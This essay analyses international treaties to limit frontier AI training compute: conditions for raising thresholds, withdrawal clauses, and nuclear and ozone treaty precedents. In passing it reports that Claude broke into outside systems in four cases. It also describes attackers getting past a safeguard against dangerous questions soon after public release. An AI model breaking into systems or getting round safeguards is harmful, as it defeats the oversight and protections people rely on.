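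He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. An exemption for national security, for example, might move AI work into military programmes with less public oversight. Negotiators should treat such an exemption as a risk, even if it would make some governments more willing to sign.

Bostrom is right that delay would harm people. Old and ill people would lose most, and he argues that poor people would too, because they tend to have fewer years left and more to gain. An ethical view that gives priority to the worst off therefore favours a shorter delay. But 62 million deaths a year is an upper limit on the number that faster AI could prevent. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from systems just short of AGI to reduce deaths slowly, since new treatments need trials and then time to reach patients worldwide.

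Even at that upper limit, a 10% risk of extinction is very large. It amounts to about 820 million expected deaths among people alive today, as many as the world now has in 13 years. If a treaty could remove most of that risk within a few years, it would be justified even without counting future generations. If it removed only one percentage point, a delay of more than a year or two would be hard to defend to people who are now ill. Supporters of a long halt could make it easier to defend by using existing models for medicine and funding faster clinical trials.

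## When the threshold should be raised or removed

People who are ill lose something in every year of a halt, so they have reason to ask what would end it. A treaty can name conditions for raising its threshold in steps. Most of the drafts describe limits that would eventually end but barely explain how. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026, is almost entirely about how the limits would end.

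### From one limit to a series of steps

Finke calls any condition that raises the limit a relaxation condition. A termination condition, which ends the treaty altogether, is an extreme kind of relaxation condition, since a high enough limit would restrict nobody. Finke has a series of gradual increases in mind.

Suppose a treaty starts with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and each increase is tenfold. Three increases would bring the limit to 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of today's largest training runs. Inspectors could study the models trained at each level before deciding on the next, so their evidence would come from models only one step below those they were about to permit. They could reverse an increase for future training runs, but not for models that developers had already trained and copied.

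Better training methods complicate this because they let developers build more capable models under the same limit. If the computation needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, after five years this would have loosened the limit more than all three increases together.

### Four tests for a condition

Finke applies four tests to possible conditions:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether people have dealt with the risks. It has to hold up when companies work hard to satisfy the letter of the condition, or when someone tries to keep the limits in place after they have stopped being useful.
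- Verifiability is whether all parties can tell that the world has met the condition.
- Preservation of sovereignty is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
- Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to make them much richer. Both the fear and the expected wealth make it important to loosen the limits at the right time. Finke also assumes that countries can't switch off each other's chips, so sovereignty matters because a government that felt trapped could break the treaty.

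| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
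| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Even if a treaty has no relaxation condition, the parties can end it if they all consent, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A party can also sometimes leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

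"Preparedness" covers research on alignment and on how models work internally, as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Each government might have to publish a plan for such upheavals before the limit could be raised.

Finke doesn't add up the ratings. If High counts for three points, Medium for two and Low for one, and the tests have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness gets 23 points out of 30. The absence of incidents comes second with 21. That high score suggests that its rating for accuracy is too generous. Finke points out that a period without incidents under restrictions is only weak evidence of what would happen without them, and that someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose. The number of incidents found also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's first search of its records missed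 one of the four cases in which Claude broke into outside systems. A treaty would also have to define which incidents matter, because one database lists 370 for 2025 alone.

### Five years, two years and four months

Nobody yet knows how to write down the condition with the best score, so Finke recommends imposing binding limits from the start and writing the conditions for loosening them later. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in which governments committed to research before they knew what to restrict. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would not delay the limits for AI because it moves much faster than ozone depletion.

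A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The conditions would need the parties' approval, which is meant to prevent the organisation from making them too lax or too strict. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Any country could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

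Finke gives no reason for choosing five years, or for making the extension two years. Five years may be enough to set up an organisation and learn how the limits affect safety research, but Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might not be enough to make AI safe. The two-year extension is harder to defend, because governments that have failed to agree for five years need some reason to expect a different result in the next two.

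Finke justifies the four-month notice period with a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free to train large models by the time the outsider could. Four months is fairly short for a treaty's notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

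This reasoning assumes a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. It doesn't work for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can reach in about twelve days. An outsider could pass that limit without building a frontier data centre, while members were still waiting for their notice to expire.

A short notice period also benefits a country that leaves the treaty at the expense of those that stay. In theory, the American chips that researchers had counted by October 2025 could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about eleven days. If the United States gave notice, other countries would have little more than four months to respond.

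Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving the treaty. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. After it left, other countries could still attack its AI projects as a last resort if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might have to accept these terms. If the United States or China left, only the other would be strong enough to enforce them, and it might prefer to start a large training run of its own.

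Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That seems right, because the clause would then mostly help members that had changed their minds.

### If the parties can't agree

On the most natural reading, Finke's treaty would end after five years unless the parties agreed otherwise. This favours whoever wants to resume development. A government that expected to win a race could reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. It would then be free of the limits without breaking the treaty or citing an extraordinary event. The limit would end all at once instead of rising in steps, and companies that saw this coming would spend the last year preparing large training runs, a problem Finke identifies with fixed time limits.

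Disagreement is also likely if every country has a veto. Finke assumes that China and all 32 members of NATO sign. If each had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a set of conditions, the chance that all 33 would accept it would be only 18%. Finke suggests that a smaller group could decide instead. If only the United States and China had to agree, the chance would be 90% on the same assumption, though those two may be the most likely to disagree.

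Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default. Their draft has no end date, and either the United States or China could veto a higher threshold or a lasting reduction. The veto over increases appears to favour whichever government wants to keep the limits. But if training methods kept improving despite the restrictions on research, AI would become more capable under an unchanged threshold, so a government that wanted faster progress might only have to veto lasting reductions.

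Nuclear treaties have used both kinds of default. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years, at which members could choose only whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority was enough, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The two governments extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

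Negotiators could also have the treaty raise the threshold by one modest step if the parties deadlock, and then require them to negotiate again. A government that wanted to resume development would gain much less by refusing to agree than under Finke's plan. Governments that wanted to keep the limits would still have a reason to propose conditions that others could accept.

### Solving the problems without making AI safe

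An expert council could make progress in preparedness easier to verify by listing specific research problems. Finke compares such a list to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics. The threshold would rise once researchers solved the listed problems.

OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven problems, Navier–Stokes, in 88 hours. Experts meant the list to measure a decade of research, but AI agents might now solve all of it in a few weeks.

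Fast solutions would be welcome if they made AI safe, but they might not. A theorem about a simplified system may not apply to the next model a company trains. A developer could also build one special model to satisfy the condition and then train its commercial models in the usual way. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover the models that the higher threshold would permit, most of which wouldn't exist yet.

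Finke sketches three problems that might go on the list. Researchers could prove that a useful class of AI systems meets its safety requirements. They could build a highly capable model that paid attackers fail to trick into harmful answers. Or they could explain everything such a model does by listing all the concepts it uses internally.

A 2025 experiment shows how the test with paid attackers could pass a safeguard that later fails. Anthropic paid people to try to get past a safeguard that blocked dangerous questions. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When Anthropic opened a version to the public, several people got past the safeguard on every question within about five days. If a treaty had raised its threshold because of the first result, it would have done so shortly before the safeguard failed.

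Finke doesn't consider any of these conditions sufficient alone. A list could still be useful if the treaty added a waiting period after the last solution, which would give people time to understand what the AI systems had found and to look for ways around it.

The council could instead estimate the overall danger. It might compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty, and recommend ending the treaty once it made little difference to that chance. (Finke's wording reverses this test, evidently by mistake.) This method would be more accurate than a list if the council's estimates were good, but no one could check them. Governments might also disagree with the council about how cautious to be, or about how much unemployment matters compared with extinction, and so refuse to be bound by its recommendation.

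### What other proposals would require

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting their halt. Alignment researchers would need to have solved problems in their field consistently for several years. Experts would have to agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI. And a globally monitored project would have to be developing AI with "due caution". World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft's articles on revision and duration contain none of these conditions, so the United States and China could lift the halt before the conditions are met or keep it after they all are.

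The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Governments would keep the ban until two conditions were met: scientists broadly agreed that "it will be done safely and controllably", and there was "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people had signed the statement by July 2026.

The ban is "not lifted before" the world meets both conditions, so they are minimum requirements, and governments could keep the ban for other reasons even after they are met. Scientists would also have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not only that someone could, so they would have to judge the developer as well as the method.

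Neither text names a judge for its conditions. The table shows who would probably have to decide, and how people could interfere.

| Condition | Likely judge | How to meet it on paper | How to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of solved alignment problems | The treaty's technical body | Count easy problems | Deny researchers the models they need |
| Scientific consensus | A panel that governments appoint | Appoint agreeable experts | Appoint a few who will always object |
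| Controls on misuse | Inspectors | Hide incidents | Cause an incident |
| A monitored global project | The member governments | Set up a project in name only | Refuse to join |
| Public support | Voters, or whoever runs the polls | Advertise heavily or ask leading questions | Spread false alarms |

A record of solved problems is the hardest of these to fake quickly, because it takes several years to build. But it may be impossible to build the right record during a halt, because researchers could become very good at aligning the models they already had and still not know whether their methods worked on stronger ones. If governments never authorised an exception for safety research, requiring such a record might keep the halt in place forever.

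Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar objection to the Statement. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a blog post that supports it, Ball would have stayed silent if the Statement had called for a permanent ban. He worried about a ban "until proven safe" because he didn't see how existing research could continue under one. The Statement doesn't demand proof, and the post replies that nobody could prove a superintelligence safe. People would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with other technologies. That answers the objection about proof, but scientists would still need something to test before they could agree.

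Consensus is hard to define and to reach. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the best ways to address them, but expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build the next ones. A treaty could require agreement from, say, 80% of a panel with a limited number of company employees, so that neither the industry nor a few sceptics could decide the result.

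Public support may be the easiest condition to manipulate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls hearing people there say things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because they feared that otherwise the public would be angry and wouldn't let them build it. For now the public seems unconvinced. In polling by the Statement's organisers, 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. A treaty would also have to specify whose support counts. Pollsters can't measure opinion in China as freely as in the United States, and people in countries without AI companies would face the same risks.

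Such conditions are easily lost when politicians write a law, as two American bills show. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* quotes both of the Statement's conditions among its findings. But the moratorium would end only when Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The pause in the bill by Sanders and Casar would end once the new department had its rules in place, which anyone could verify, even if the rules didn't work.

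### How countries left earlier treaties

Finke surveys treaties on subjects including nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the climate. None specifies a goal that would end the treaty once met. They mostly set rules for countries that want to leave early. An AI treaty that set conditions for relaxing its limits would therefore be new.

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, and it took effect in August 1923. According to the copy of its text at the National Library of New Zealand, any country could end the treaty by giving two years' notice, but no earlier than 31 December 1936. According to the UK Parliament treaty record, Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on that date. The treaty therefore lasted a little over 13 years, not the 24 that Finke gives.

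The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have. Japan objected to this lower rank, and its ambassador explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that it wanted to abolish such ratios. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the following year it began building the Yamato, one of the two heaviest battleships in history. An AI treaty that froze the American lead would give China a similar grievance, even if its conditions for relaxing the limits measured safety well.

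The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles and had no end date. Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its "supreme interests". The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Russia could object but couldn't stop the withdrawal. Outsiders can thus give a member a reason to leave, as in Finke's scenario, and the member alone decides whether the reason is good enough.

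The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause, with a notice period of three months, not the six that Finke gives. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave. Many governments have never recognised the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty should at least require a country that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again before leaving.

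The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a stricter withdrawal rule. A member must give 12 months' notice and can't leave while it is taking part in an armed conflict. This rule would be useful in an AI treaty, since a government would be most tempted to start a forbidden training run during a war. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and the leading AI powers might also refuse such a clause.

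### Changing the number without ending the treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a different model. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties can then adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most developing countries and most developed ones. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and governments don't have to ratify the protocol again.

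This let the parties update the limits as the science advanced, without anyone having to threaten to leave. The original protocol would only have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

An AI treaty would need much more frequent reviews, because a threshold could lose most of its meaning in four years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body gather evidence for these reviews by testing models trained within the limits. All members would meet every three years to review the treaty, though Scher and colleagues admit this may not be often enough.

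The Montreal adjustments also moved only towards tighter limits. Members of an AI treaty would have to both lower and raise its threshold, and the two decisions should require different majorities. A simple majority could be enough to lower it when training methods improved. Raising it could require two-thirds of the members, including both the United States and China, and a finding by the expert panel that the relaxation conditions had been met. No single government could then weaken the treaty by blocking every reduction, though the United States or China could still block an increase.

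Countries that dislike being outvoted might insist on a right to leave, and a superpower could probably leave whatever the rules were. Negotiators could limit the damage by giving different parts of the treaty different lifetimes. Most of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 expired at the end of 1936, but Part IV, which restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships, remained in force "without limit of time" (copy at the National Library of New Zealand). An AI treaty could likewise let its threshold expire while chip registers and inspections continued. Governments would then still know who was training large models, and could agree on a new limit without finding all the chips again.
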